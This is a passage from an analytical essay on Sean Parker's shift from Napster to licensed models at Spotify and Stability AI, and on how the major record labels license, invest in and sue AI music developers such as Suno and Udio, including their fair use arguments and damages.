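| EMI | 39,131 | 2% | Passed to Universal |
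| Merlin | 19,565 | 1% | Sold everything, probably for more than $100 million |

The percentages fell because Spotify kept issuing shares to new investors. Warner's 4% had shrunk to roughly 1.9% when Spotify listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2018. Music Business Worldwide estimated that the original 18%, diluted over ten years, was worth about $2.6 billion.

The labels got nearly a fifth of Spotify for about the price of a used car because the shares were part of the payment for their licences. Cooke (2018), in *Warner confirms it has cashed in $400 million of Spotify stock*, says that all three majors and Merlin got shares in their first licensing deals. The Local's *Music biz snapped up Spotify shares* suggested that the arrangement helped to explain how Spotify had built such a large catalogue so quickly. At the price Parker reportedly paid for his own stake in 2010, an undiluted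 18% would have been worth about $54 million, which gives a rough idea of what the licences cost Spotify on top of royalties.

The company Parker joined had already given record companies equity as part of licensing deals, so he did not invent the method. He still had to spend two years on the American agreements. The majors are now shareholders in Stability AI too, through a funding round that *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model* (Dina, 2026) puts at $76 million.

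The method also gives record companies a reason to want the new service to succeed. All the big companies held shares in Spotify from the start, so none had to worry that granting a licence would mainly enrich a rival. Bertelsmann's competitors had that worry about Napster.

### The bid for Warner Music

In March 2011, when Warner had still not agreed to a US deal with Spotify, Complete Music Update's *Napster co-founder linked to Warner bid* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Parker had joined the investors Ron Burkle and Doug Teitelbaum in trying to buy Warner. According to Hits Daily Double's *Sean Parker part of Burkle group*, the journalist Peter Kafka had traced Parker's interest to a letter that Burkle's team sent to Warner's bankers early in the auction.

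Some people told Kafka that Parker wanted to buy Warner to get Spotify its licence. Kafka did not think this made much sense. It would have been an expensive way to get a licence, and Complete Music Update expected Parker to contribute little of the money and mainly give strategic advice. But even as a small shareholder, Parker might have encouraged Warner to be more adventurous.

The bid failed when Warner accepted $3.3 billion from the industrialist Len Blavatnik that May, as the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported, and Burkle was among more than a dozen unsuccessful suitors. In September, Wayne Rosso, a music entrepreneur, wrote on his blog that Parker and Burkle were preparing an offer for EMI. An executive who knew about the bids told Pham (2011), in *Is Facebook, Spotify investor Sean Parker interested in EMI buy?*, that Parker was not involved.

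The Warner episode is weak evidence because it rests entirely on reports of a losing bid. If the reports are right, Parker was willing to become a part-owner of the kind of company that had sued him, though that didn't mean he thought record companies were doing a good job.

### Screening Room

Parker's attempt to sell new films to people at home fits his argument less well, because he asked permission first and still seems to have been refused. Fortune's *Sean Parker*, an index of the magazine's coverage of him, lists a story about the $50 plan dated 10 March 2016. Parker and Akkaraju needed agreement from the studios, which owned the films, and needed the cinemas not to punish any studio that agreed.

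They tried to win over the cinemas by offering them up to $20 of each $50 fee. Each customer would also have got two tickets to see the same film in a cinema. The plan's supporters included the directors Peter Jackson, Steven Spielberg and J. J. Abrams, but Christopher Nolan joined Cameron in opposing it. The National Association of Theatre Owners, the American cinemas' trade body, said studios and cinemas should work out any new way of releasing films without a third party.

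Studios had reason to hesitate before signing with Screening Room. Cinemas were their biggest customers for new films, and a studio that joined alone risked a fight with all of them. The record companies had a similar worry about Tower Records when Napster approached them. By the time Parker was negotiating for Spotify, Tower had closed its American shops, and the record companies had much less to protect.

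Parker may still have benefited from the attempt. In September 2019 Fortune reported that he had invested in Jackson's visual effects studio, Weta Digital, and Cameron later joined Stability AI's board. Parker evidently kept good relations with the film industry after the refusal, though Screening Room never got the films.

### The argument at its strongest

Parker's published remarks are too brief to amount to an argument. Together with his career they suggest one, which might run like this, in wording that is not his:

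1. A copyright lawsuit can close a company before it has earned any money.
2. Rights holders control the music that users want, and clever engineering does not change that.
3. Rights holders who become partners bring things that are hard to get without them, such as well-organised data, access to artists and credibility.
4. Rights holders will agree soon enough, and on terms that leave the company with a business.

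If all four are true, a company that hopes to last should ask before it uses anybody's music. The fourth is easy to overlook, but it matters because the first three explain why permission is worth having and don't help a company that asks and is refused.

**Lawsuits.** Napster is a clear example of the first premise, since it stopped file sharing nineteen months after the record companies sued. But the premise is only that this can happen, and someone starting a company would want to know how often it does. Slashdot quotes the Washington Post's view that Napster inspired later founders to break rules and grow until they could get the rules changed. The Post's examples are Airbnb and Uber, which both survived.

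Suno is a closer example, from AI music. The major record companies sued it in June 2024, and seventeen months later Warner settled and signed a deal with it. Suno's co-founder Mikey Shulman has since defended the product in interviews while the other majors' claims continue, as MusicRadar's *We’re the Ozempic of the music industry* reports. Napster was offline after about the same length of time in court. One difference is the preliminary injunction against Napster. Lawsuits are most dangerous to a young company when a court acts before the company has the money or users to bargain with, and Parker experienced the worst case at Napster.

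Acunto (2026), who now runs the company called Napster, disagrees about why the original failed. He argues in Fortune that people were right to want instant access to all music and that the business model for it "didn't exist yet". He has an interest in saying so, because he is trying to present the name as respectable. But his argument has some merit, because Napster's 2001 subscription plan was untested. The lawsuit and the missing business model made each other worse. Napster needed licences to prove that subscriptions would sell, but the labels wouldn't grant them without better evidence.

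**Control of the music.** Spotify supports the second premise well. It had a good product, rich investors and millions of European users, but it could not launch in the United States until the record companies agreed. Napster supports the premise too, since the owners of nearly all the music its users wanted objected.

The premise applies less obviously to AI. A fan who wants Dale Moss singing "Tuesday Ferry" will not accept another singer, but somebody who asks a music model for a slow waltz wants a good waltz and may neither know nor care which recordings the developer used. Rights holders control the best-known recordings, but the courts are still deciding whether a developer needs their permission to train on them. Parker's experience at Spotify doesn't resolve that question, because nobody doubted that a streaming service needed a licence.

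**What partners bring.** The labels' shares and the size of Spotify's catalogue support part of the third premise. A licence can also give a developer cleaner files and more accurate information about each recording than it could collect by itself. Akkaraju told an audience in September 2026 that he found it "incomprehensible" to build tools for creators without creators (Cheng, 2026, *Stability AI CEO*). Consulting musicians is sensible, because professionals will quickly notice if a tool doesn't suit how they work, but a licence from a record company does not by itself involve them.

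Parker knew that labels and artists could want different things. At a festival in 2012 he predicted a fight between them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SXSW 2012* (2012). He also promised that Spotify would bring the record industry more money than iTunes in under two years. Coldplay, the Black Keys and Paul McCartney were then keeping some or all of their music off the service. Companies that owned shares in Spotify could license recordings to it, but they could not make every artist like the arrangement, and the most famous had enough power to refuse.

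Parker's career gives mixed evidence on the fourth premise, that rights holders will say yes. The labels refused Napster, which asked seriously only after they had sued it. They agreed to license Spotify in the United States after two years of talks. The film studios never publicly agreed to Screening Room. Asking early is therefore not enough. Parker told Leaf that Spotify was different because the industry's "apocalyptic scenario" had already happened. CD sales kept falling, 99-cent downloads were not making up for the loss, and the labels were at last willing to try something else.

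A decade of unlicensed copying, which Napster had started, helped make the labels willing to license Spotify, and that complicates Parker's whole argument. He used the copying in his pitch, too, when he told people to accept that the war on piracy was lost. Complete Music Update wrote that something else would have challenged the record industry if Napster had not. That seems right, given how quickly other file-sharing programs appeared, but the labels would still have become more willing to license because of somebody's infringement. Lemley's observation about who gained from Napster applies to Parker, who lost at Napster and then held shares in Spotify, which benefited from Napster's effect on the market.

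Something similar may be true of AI music. The major labels signed their agreements with Stability AI after Suno and Udio had shown that unlicensed models could make popular music generators. That timing doesn't show that the unlicensed developers caused the agreements, but a record company has a stronger reason to support a product it partly owns when it sees people using one it doesn't control. A developer that asks permission first can therefore benefit from competitors that didn't.

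Parker's career best supports the second premise, at least for services that play existing music. It shows that the first premise can come true, but not how likely that is. The third is well supported for catalogues but less so for artists, and the fourth seems to depend heavily on how worried rights holders are when someone asks for permission.

### A change of mind or a better method

Parker may have come to believe that musicians and record companies ought to decide how others use their work, or he may simply have concluded that asking permission is the better way to build a music company. His promise to work within the rules fits either explanation. So does his remark about forgiveness, at least as 24matins reports it, because he says only that something turned out badly.

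Parker's time at Spotify is the best evidence that he changed. He told Leaf that he had learned persistence and patience there, and he contrasted the work with Facebook's motto about moving fast and breaking things. He spent seven years on the board of a company that depended on record companies' goodwill. Someone who still thought of them only as an obstacle would probably have found the role unbearable or been bad at it.

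His public statements from those years suggest the opposite. In a 2011 talk published by Worth, Parker complained that the record companies had spent ten years failing to adopt new models. He said the right model was one Napster had proposed eleven years earlier, in which people listen to their friends' music free and eventually subscribe or pay to take it with them. By his account, the labels' mistake was turning Napster down, and a huge amount of value had disappeared while everyone waited for Spotify. Neither this explanation nor the one he gave the same year about bad hiring involves Napster's failure to ask permission before it launched.

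Parker was also dismissive of the work record companies did. At another conference that year, he said cheap digital distribution had removed the limits that shaped the old business, so the departments inside a record company no longer made sense, VentureBeat reported. He wasn't sure why a musician would sign with one at all. He also called Spotify an attempt to finish what he had started at Napster, according to All About Jazz's *I'm Not Sure Why You Would Sign with a Record Label*. He had reportedly joined a bid to buy Warner only months earlier.

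Parker's goal seems to have stayed much the same. At both Napster and Spotify, he wanted people to have all the world's music in front of them and to find more of it through their friends. He told Leaf in 2018 that his one regret about Spotify was that it had never become properly social, as Napster had been to some extent when users could look through one another's collections. In his early Napster document, he had already written about wooing record companies, though only as a step towards undermining them. By 2010 he had dropped the idea of launching without a licence.

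The business explanation fits the record better, though it doesn't rule out a change of heart. People often change their methods before their principles. Parker made the sharpest of these remarks fifteen years ago, and his views have probably changed somewhat since he was nineteen.

His motives matter mainly because they affect what he would do if permission became less useful. If American courts decided that training a model on copyrighted recordings is fair use, Stability AI could train on new recordings without paying for a licence, and the first premise would be much weaker. A director who believed that rights holders should decide would want to keep asking, while one who asked because lawsuits are dangerous might stop unless the data and goodwill were worth the price. The choice would still be hard to interpret, because the major labels now own part of the company and would want a say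 in the decision.

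## Why the record companies license, invest and sue

In public, the three majors take much the same position on AI music. They will support it if developers get rights holders' permission and pay them, and they will sue developers who don't. When the company announced an alliance with Stability AI in October 2025, Universal's chief digital officer, Michael Nash, said Universal would "only consider advancing AI tools and products based on models that are trained responsibly", according to Stability AI (2025). Three weeks later Dennis Kooker, who runs Sony Music's digital business, said Sony wanted partners who understood that they needed "proper licenses", as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals with new AI music platform* reported.

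TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership* quotes the conditions that Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, sets for calling AI "pro-artist". The developer must commit to licensed models and reflect the value of music on and off its service. Artists and songwriters must also be able to opt in before anyone uses their names, likenesses, voices or compositions in new AI songs.

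At a conference on 2 December 2026, Lofai Lo, Warner's president for the Asia-Pacific region, described lawsuits and licences as parts of one policy. He said the industry should push for legislation and licensing, and that "if there are bad players, we need to find legal solutions" (Ang, 2026, *The music industry is slowly making peace with AI*). The threat of a lawsuit makes a licence worth buying, because a developer that can copy recordings without consequences has little reason to pay for them. Each licence sold in turn strengthens the record companies' case on the fourth fair use factor. *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026) described the licences as a way to turn AI music companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers.

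By late 2025 some of those potential customers had a lot of money. Suno was taking in $200 million a year, and investors had just valued it at $2.45 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for ‘next-generation’ AI music platform*. In 2001 Napster had offered the record industry $200 million a year from subscriptions it had not yet sold. When Warner settled with Suno, Kyncl cited Suno's rapid growth in users and revenue as a reason for the deal.

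Oreskovic (2025), in *What Warner Music’s settlement with Suno says about the AI bubble*, compared Warner's lawsuit against Suno, which settled after little more than a year, with Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube, which lasted seven. He concluded that the labels didn't expect the AI bubble to burst soon. That may be right, but Warner may also have worried about losing on fair use, or noticed that Suno had just raised $250 million and could afford to pay.

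### The agreements with Stability AI

Universal announced its alliance with Stability AI on 30 October 2025. The law firm Manatt pointed out in *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* that Universal had no lawsuit against the company to settle. Stability AI's researchers and product teams promised to work with Universal and its artists to learn what musicians need from new tools and how they adopt them. The artists' feedback would then guide the development of "fully licensed, commercially safe AI music tools". The announcement gave no financial terms or release date and named no artists or products.

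A similar agreement with Warner followed on 19 November. According to Stability AI (2025), the two companies would develop professional tools using "ethically trained models" and work directly with artists. They also promised "new pathways for revenue" but did not say what these were or how the money would be divided.

Reports differ on whether the majors also let Stability AI train on their catalogues. 24matins reported that all three had done so, and Interspace Music called the Universal and Warner deals licensing agreements. But neither deal's announcement mentions permission to train on the label's recordings or compositions. The companies could have kept such a licence private, though both majors announced licences for another developer, Udio, at almost the same time. Universal settled with Udio a day before the Stability AI announcement, and Universal Music Group (2025) said the settlement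 came with "new license agreements for recorded music and publishing". Warner announced its Udio licence about an hour after announcing its partnership with Stability AI.

Stability AI's announcements with Universal and Warner both say that the company had trained its existing Stable Audio models exclusively on licensed data. If so, it got that data from other rights holders before it started working with the two labels. Its later statement that it trained Stable Audio 3.0 on fully licensed data therefore doesn't show that the company used the major labels' music.

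Sony has no known agreement with Stability AI beyond its investment. The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA* found no announced Sony partnership comparable to Universal's and Warner's, so the report that all three majors licensed their catalogues has the least support for Sony.

Most likely, Universal and Warner agreed to joint research and access to artists, and any training licence is either private or still to come. This affects the case for Parker's approach, because one benefit of partnering with rights holders should be better training data. Akkaraju said in August 2026 that Stability AI's investors provide capital, "expertise, credibility, and direct connection to artists", but he did not mention recordings.

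### The August 2026 funding round

On 25 August 2026 Stability AI announced that it had raised $76 million in a Series B, usually a company's second big sale of shares to professional investors. It named eleven participants. Six were new shareholders: the three majors, the games publisher Electronic Arts, AMD Ventures and Pacific Alliance Ventures. The other five, Parker, Schmidt and the investment firms Coatue, Greycroft and Kadmos Capital, had invested in the previous round.

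Stability AI did not say how much each investor put into the $76 million round. Some coverage suggests that the record companies supplied most of it. The Next Web, for example, credits the money to the majors and Electronic Arts in its headline, although it lists the other investors in the article. An equal split would be about $7 million each, or $21 million from the majors together, but investors in the same round often put in very different amounts.

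The company also said it had raised $232 million since Akkaraju became chief executive in June 2024, through two sales of shares and some convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Excluding the Series B, the total is $156 million, about twice the $80 million that newspapers reported for the 2024 rescue. The difference presumably came from the notes or from investors who joined after the rescue.

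Stability AI did not disclose its valuation, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the company the majors own. If it was worth $1 billion after the round, as it was in 2022, the investors' combined $76 million bought 7.6%, and a major that paid $7 million got 0.7%. At a valuation of $300 million, the same $7 million would have bought about 2.3%. Universal's original stake in Spotify was 5%.

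Stability AI's five directors are Parker, Akkaraju, Cameron, Laffont of Coatue and Dana Settle of Greycroft, none of whom comes from a record company. The majors probably can't direct Stability AI by voting their shares, though they may have negotiated other rights as shareholders.

### The majors' deals with other developers

The majors have given other AI companies clearer permission to use their music. Udio's licences from Universal and Warner cover recordings and compositions. Udio plans a subscription service that will let users make remixes, covers and new songs with the voices and compositions of musicians who agree to take part. Sony did not settle with Udio when Universal and Warner did. In April 2026 a judge let Sony pursue a claim that Udio had evaded YouTube's protections against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal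 Bid* (2026).

Warner settled with Suno on 25 November 2025. Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026 and bought Songkick, a concert listings service, from Warner, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. Suno released the first of the new models, v6, on 9 September 2026. It developed v6 with Warner, the digital distributor Believe and BMG (a newer Bertelsmann company than the one that sued Napster). Despite Warner's involvement, Suno did not say which catalogues it had trained on or how much music they contained, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*.

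Klay Vision, a Los Angeles start-up, is the only developer in this group with licences from all three majors. It announced separate agreements with their record companies and publishers on 20 November 2025. Its co-founder Thomas Hesse is a former Sony Music executive, and Nash said Universal had helped to develop Klay's product and business model. The Associated Press reported that the companies had released few details (*Sony, Warner, Universal sign AI music licensing deals with startup Klay*, North State Journal). *Major Labels Announce Deal with AI Music Startup* (Moderelli, 2025) cited a Bloomberg report that subscribers would be able to remake songs in different styles.

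Spotify's agreement with Universal, which dates from 21 May 2026, lets subscribers who pay extra make AI covers and remixes of songs by musicians who have agreed to take part. Spotify said the arrangement rests on "consent, credit, and compensation". The companies did not disclose financial terms or name any participating artists, according to Claims Journal's *Spotify Strikes Deal With Universal Music* (2026).

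| Deal | What the label licenses | Who uses it | Do artists opt in? | Can output leave the service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Warner with Stability AI, October and November 2025 | No catalogue licence announced | Professional musicians, songwriters and producers | Artists advise on the tools; no opt-in rule announced | Not stated for the joint tools |
| Universal with Udio, October 2025 | Recordings and compositions | Udio subscribers | Reportedly yes | No |
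| Warner with Udio, November 2025 | Recordings and compositions | Udio subscribers | Yes, for voices and compositions | No, at least until the new service opens |
| Warner with Suno, November 2025 | Music for training new models, plus voices, likenesses and compositions | Anyone using Suno | Yes, for names, likenesses, voices and compositions | Yes, with a paid account and usually a monthly limit |
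| All three majors with Klay, November 2025 | Recordings and compositions | Klay subscribers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Universal with Spotify, May 2026 | Recordings and compositions, for covers and remixes | Premium subscribers who pay extra | Yes | Other Spotify users can play it; no export announced |

An opt-in may let an artist decide whether fans can generate songs in her voice but give her no say over whether the developer trains on her recordings. The deal Warner announced with Suno gives artists control over their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI songs, but the announcement doesn't mention recordings used as training data. Under terms like these, Dale Moss could keep his voice off Suno while Redwing Records licensed his recording of "Tuesday Ferry" for training.

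Universal's arrangement with Udio may be broader. The trade blog AI Musicpreneur says artists who join will earn money from training and from what subscribers make with their music. Universal's announcement does not mention a choice for artists. Some musicians doubt that the labels had the right to make these deals, and their union sued Universal and Warner over them in 2026, according to Paste's *Musicians union sues UMG and Warner Music over AI use*.

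### Whether AI songs can leave the service

Universal and Warner disagree about downloads. Universal's settlement with Udio follows a "walled garden" model, in which users can't download AI songs or distribute them elsewhere, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal*. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, said Udio turned off downloads as soon as it settled, and many paying users protested and apparently left.

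Warner let Suno keep offering downloads to paying customers. Most will have a monthly limit and can buy more downloads, but Rolling Stone India reported that downloads would remain unlimited in Suno Studio, the version for heavy users. Some songs made on Suno can also go to ordinary streaming services through Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore.

Record companies care about this because streaming services pay rights holders from a shared pool of money, mostly according to how often people play their music. An AI song uploaded from Suno to a streaming service competes for that pool. The streaming service Tidal reported in November 2026 that AI had generated 43% of the tracks uploaded to it in the previous three months, according to Ang. AI's share of listening may be much smaller, since many uploads hardly get played.

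Spotify instead plans for fans' remixes to add to the original artist's income. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the original artists would get the royalties and that plays of a remix would count towards the original song in Spotify's charts. Gustav Söderström, one of Spotify's two chief executives, said a fan's remix would increase the artist's share of the streaming pool. If the plan works, Moss would earn money from a popular remix of "Tuesday Ferry", whereas a similar-sounding song from Suno would compete with him.

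Stability AI doesn't fit Universal's walled garden. Anyone can download Stable Audio 3.0 and run it, and a plugin puts it inside the software musicians already use to make records. Universal has nevertheless invested in the company. Universal probably has less to fear from a model that is not known to contain its recordings. Professional musicians also need to export their work from the tool so they can release it.

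### What shares add to a licence

A licence fee pays a record company for the use of its music, while the value of its shares in an AI developer depends on how well the developer's whole business does. Suppose Redwing Records charges a developer $1 million a year for its catalogue and buys 2% of the developer for $2 million. If the developer fails after three years, Redwing has earned $3 million in fees and lost $2 million on the shares. If another company buys the developer for $1 billion, Redwing's shares bring in $20 million, provided the developer has not diluted Redwing's 2% stake by issuing more shares.

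The shares can also gain value from products that don't use Redwing's music. Stability AI makes tools for images, video and games, so the majors could profit from a successful film tool that involves no music.

Equity also gives the majors some protection if they lose in court. If American judges decide that training is fair use, developers may stop paying for training licences, but the majors will still own their shares. But such a ruling would also help Stability AI's unlicensed competitors and could make the company less valuable.

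The majors' first Spotify shares cost them almost nothing. They probably paid cash for their Stability AI shares, since the company described the $76 million as new capital. They could lose that money, because Stability AI had nearly run out of funds two years earlier.

Stability AI also benefits from the majors' investment, which gives it credibility with musicians and perhaps makes the majors less likely to sue it. However, an investment alone does not prevent them from suing, and Stability AI did not announce any promise from them not to. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Sony, Warner join $76M funding round in Stability AI* notes that Stability AI still faces copyright lawsuits in other parts of its business.

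### Whether the majors can choose the winners

A record company that owns part of one AI developer, licenses others and sues the rest could use its licences and lawsuits to help its own investment. It could offer Stability AI cheap licences, charge competitors more and keep an unlicensed competitor in court until its money ran out. The three majors control so much well-known music that a developer who wants a full catalogue needs licences from all of them. Now that each owns part of Stability AI, they may have less reason to help its competitors.

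The Next Web comes close to making this objection. Stability AI had said licensed platforms would win only if they gave people a better experience than unlicensed ones, and the article observed that "the labels holding the shares are the ones who will judge it".

The majors have already used lawsuits to change competing products. Udio gave up downloads when it settled with Universal, and Suno agreed with Warner to withdraw all its existing models. Warner's permission did not protect Suno from the other two majors. Nine days after Suno released v6, Universal and Sony sued it again, this time over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026) reports that they argue Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music. Suno denies this and says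 it used licensed content, its users' creations and its own work, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026).

There is less evidence that the majors are favouring Stability AI. On 10 September 2026, sixteen days after the funding announcement, Universal signed a multi-year licensing agreement with ElevenLabs, best known for AI voices. According to ElevenLabs (2026), the two will develop audio products for artists and songwriters, whom Stability AI also wants as customers. Universal has licensed Udio, Klay and Spotify too, and none of the announcements describes an exclusive licence. Universal owns shares in Stability AI, but neither company has publicly announced a licence for Universal's catalogue.

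The majors also don't seem to be acting together. Warner helped build the Suno model that Universal and Sony say is illegal, and Sony continued its lawsuit against Udio after the other two settled. Their financial interest in Stability AI is probably too small to make them cooperate, since a stake worth several million dollars would hardly persuade a major to turn down much larger fees from a company like Suno.

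The majors' announcements do not address the objection directly. In the Udio announcement, Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, said he wanted "a healthy commercial AI ecosystem" in which musicians, music companies and technology companies could all do well. A lawyer for the majors could add that copyright exists partly so that owners can choose who uses their work. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point when it refused to set a royalty for Napster. This argument is a good defense of a company that decides alone. It would be much weaker if the three majors had agreed on whom to license, because competition law is stricter about agreements between rivals. Their disagreement over Suno makes such an agreement unlikely.

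The majors can slow a developer down even without favouring anyone. Söderström said in February 2026 that Spotify's remix technology was ready and that "the absence of a rights framework" was holding it back. By the end of October, Spotify had licences from Universal, Believe, the publisher Kobalt and Merlin, but it was still negotiating with Sony and Warner. It planned to launch early in 2027 and had said it didn't need every major to do so. A small start-up would find it harder to wait that long or to launch with only part of the catalogue.

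Artists can also delay a licensed service. They can keep their songs out of Spotify's remix tool even if their label has signed, and Spotify and Universal have been meeting with artists individually to persuade them to take part. Today's biggest stars have reportedly been harder to sign up than some veteran acts.

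## The case for training without permission

Suno released its first models without a licence from any of the major labels, and argues that it didn't need one because its training was fair use. Its lawyers made this argument most fully in August 2024, in their first reply to the labels' lawsuit. Udio uses the same law firm and pleads fair use in the same words, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*.

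### Suno's fair use argument

Suno (2024) told the court that it had trained on essentially every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet, tens of millions of them, presumably including some the majors owned. But it said the model had learned only statistical patterns, such as how drumming differs between country and hip-hop or what shape a pop song usually has. Nobody owns a genre or a style, and human musicians learn them from other people's records too.

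The legal argument has three steps:

1. Suno made its training copies inside the company, where the public never heard them.
2. The songs that users generate contain no sounds from anybody's recording, and copyright in a recording does not forbid imitation, which is why Taylor Swift could re-record her old albums while someone else owned the originals.
3. Courts have repeatedly allowed hidden copying on the way to a lawful product. Google scanned whole university libraries to make books searchable. Accolade, a games developer, copied Sega's code so that it could make its own games for Sega's console.

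The second step is fairly secure against the record companies. Suno says the companies lobbied for federal copyright in recordings, and that Congress added the rule about imitation in 1971 because many in the industry feared lawsuits over records that merely sounded alike. The major labels do not claim in their complaint that Suno's songs infringe their recordings.

However, the rule covers only recordings. When the majors' lawyers gave Suno the words of "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of its style, they got back a song with the original's distinctive chorus rhythm and a similar melody. Suno replied that these features appear in hundreds of other recordings of the song and belong to the composition, which two unrelated publishers own. That is a good answer to a record company, but it would be a poor defense if a publisher sued over the composition.

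The third step is harder to judge. Google's search engine and most of Suno's other examples help people find or check existing works. Accolade is a better precedent because it later competed with Sega. But Accolade copied code to learn how a machine worked, while Suno copied recordings to learn how music sounds, and the sound is what listeners pay for. Suno also wrote that no American court had ever ruled against this kind of hidden copying, but one did six months later in a case about legal research software.

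### Who would gain from a duty to license

Suno also argues that the majors are using copyright to keep out competition. It estimates that they control well over 75% of the recordings Americans listen to, and cites a finding by the Copyright Royalty Board, which sets some American royalty rates, that the majors could use their combined market power to avoid competing on price. Their contracts also commonly stopped streaming services from favouring cheaper labels. In 2020 a federal appeals court agreed that they had used their power to get excessive royalties.

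If developers had to license everything they trained on, the owners of the largest catalogues would largely decide who could build a general music model, and they would probably favour wealthy developers. At a hypothetical $1 each, twenty million recordings would cost a start-up $20 million before it had a product. Suno is a weak example of a company that licensing would shut out, since investors valued it at $5.4 billion in June 2026, but a university laboratory or a new competitor could not pay as much. A small developer can still license a smaller catalogue, as Stability AI did before it had an agreement with any major label. That might be enough for a useful tool, though perhaps not for one that can imitate every kind of music.

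Suno uses the same facts to plead copyright misuse, a defence that stops an owner from enforcing a copyright while abusing it. It alleged that the majors had pressed licensees to adopt "no AI" terms and may have refused, through the RIAA, to deal with AI start-ups at all. The second allegation looks weaker now that all three majors have licensed AI developers. Napster's misuse defence failed in 2001, but early in 2002 Patel let it gather evidence about two download services that the majors owned jointly. Napster went bankrupt before she could decide whether the evidence supported the defence.

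Suno's argument from the industry's history is less persuasive. The company points out that musicians campaigned against records in the 1930s, synthesisers in the 1960s and drum machines in the 1980s. These examples show that fears about new music technology are often exaggerated, but building a synthesiser didn't require copying millions of recordings.

### Universal and Sony against Suno

The major labels sued Suno over 560 recordings in federal court in Massachusetts. Universal and Sony have continued without Warner, which settled, and their licensing talks with Suno have reportedly stalled, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*. The two labels claim that Suno infringed their copyrights directly by making copies itself, so unlike the record companies that sued Napster, they don't have to prove what Suno knew about anyone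 else's copying.

In its first answer, Suno said only that it had respected paywalls and passwords, not where its recordings came from. In May 2025 it told the labels that it had downloaded audio from YouTube. Suno (2026) formally admitted this on 1 September, adding that it had used YT-DLP, a free program.

Universal and Sony accuse Suno of "stream ripping" from YouTube, which means saving a permanent copy of something a site offers only for streaming. They say that YouTube's "rolling cipher" hides the address of the underlying media file and that Suno broke the cipher. A section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Suno replied that this section covers controls on access, not on copying, and that anyone can watch YouTube.

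On 18 August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor let the labels add the claim. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that he found it plausible but wanted evidence of how the cipher and the download programs work, since the programs might reach the music by an authorised route. The labels are seeking up to $2,500 per act of circumvention. Suno called the claim a "gambit" to avoid the fair use defence, and it could matter even if Suno wins on fair use. Suno's own position is a little awkward, because that same month it published terms of service that forbid users to take songs from its site by stream ripping.

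The labels had also used Audible Magic, a service that recognises recordings, to search Suno's training data. They asked to add 61,026 recordings to the case and described these as a small fraction of the matches. Saylor refused because adding so many works would delay a decision on fair use, which he expected to settle the main issue. In June a New York judge had refused for similar reasons to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to its case against Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*.

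Saylor had said that the labels could file a separate case, so in September they sued over 60,202 recordings. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno again admitted using YouTube audio and again pleaded fair use and misuse. On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first. In the first case, Saylor gave the two sides until 20 November 2026 to finish gathering facts about the circumvention claim. Initial expert reports are then due on 28 January 2027, and both sides have until 22 June 2027 to ask for a decision without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A ruling on fair use before the second half of 2027 therefore seems unlikely, whereas the record companies got their injunction against Napster less than eight months after they sued.

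Other plaintiffs are attacking what Suno's models produce. The country singer Tony Justice has brought a proposed class action for independent artists, and Suno answered that none of its users' songs contains anything like a sample (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno argues none of the millions of tracks made on its platform*). In August 2026 Saylor let claims about Suno's output and its stream ripping go ahead (Music Business Worldwide, *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno*). In November the owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music also sued Suno (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*).

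### The $9.15 billion figure

US law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone infringes wilfully. For the 61,026 recordings that the labels tried to add, the calculation is:

61,026 × $150,000 = $9,153,900,000, or about $9.15 billion.

Because Saylor refused that request, the maximum award is now $84 million for the 560 recordings in the first case and about $9.03 billion for the 60,202 in the second. To reach those amounts, Suno would have to lose on fair use, the labels would have to prove that they own each recording and that Suno infringed it wilfully, and the jury would have to choose the highest amount for every recording. None of this has been decided yet.

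| Damages per recording | When the amount applies | Total for 60,202 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Lowest award for innocent infringement | $12 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $45 million |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $1.8 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $9.03 billion |

Suno has pleaded innocent infringement, which is hard to argue because it knew its data probably included the majors' recordings. But it can say that it honestly believed training was fair use, and that some judges have since agreed. Such a belief would weigh against a finding of wilful infringement, since a wilful infringer normally knows that the copying is illegal or doesn't care.

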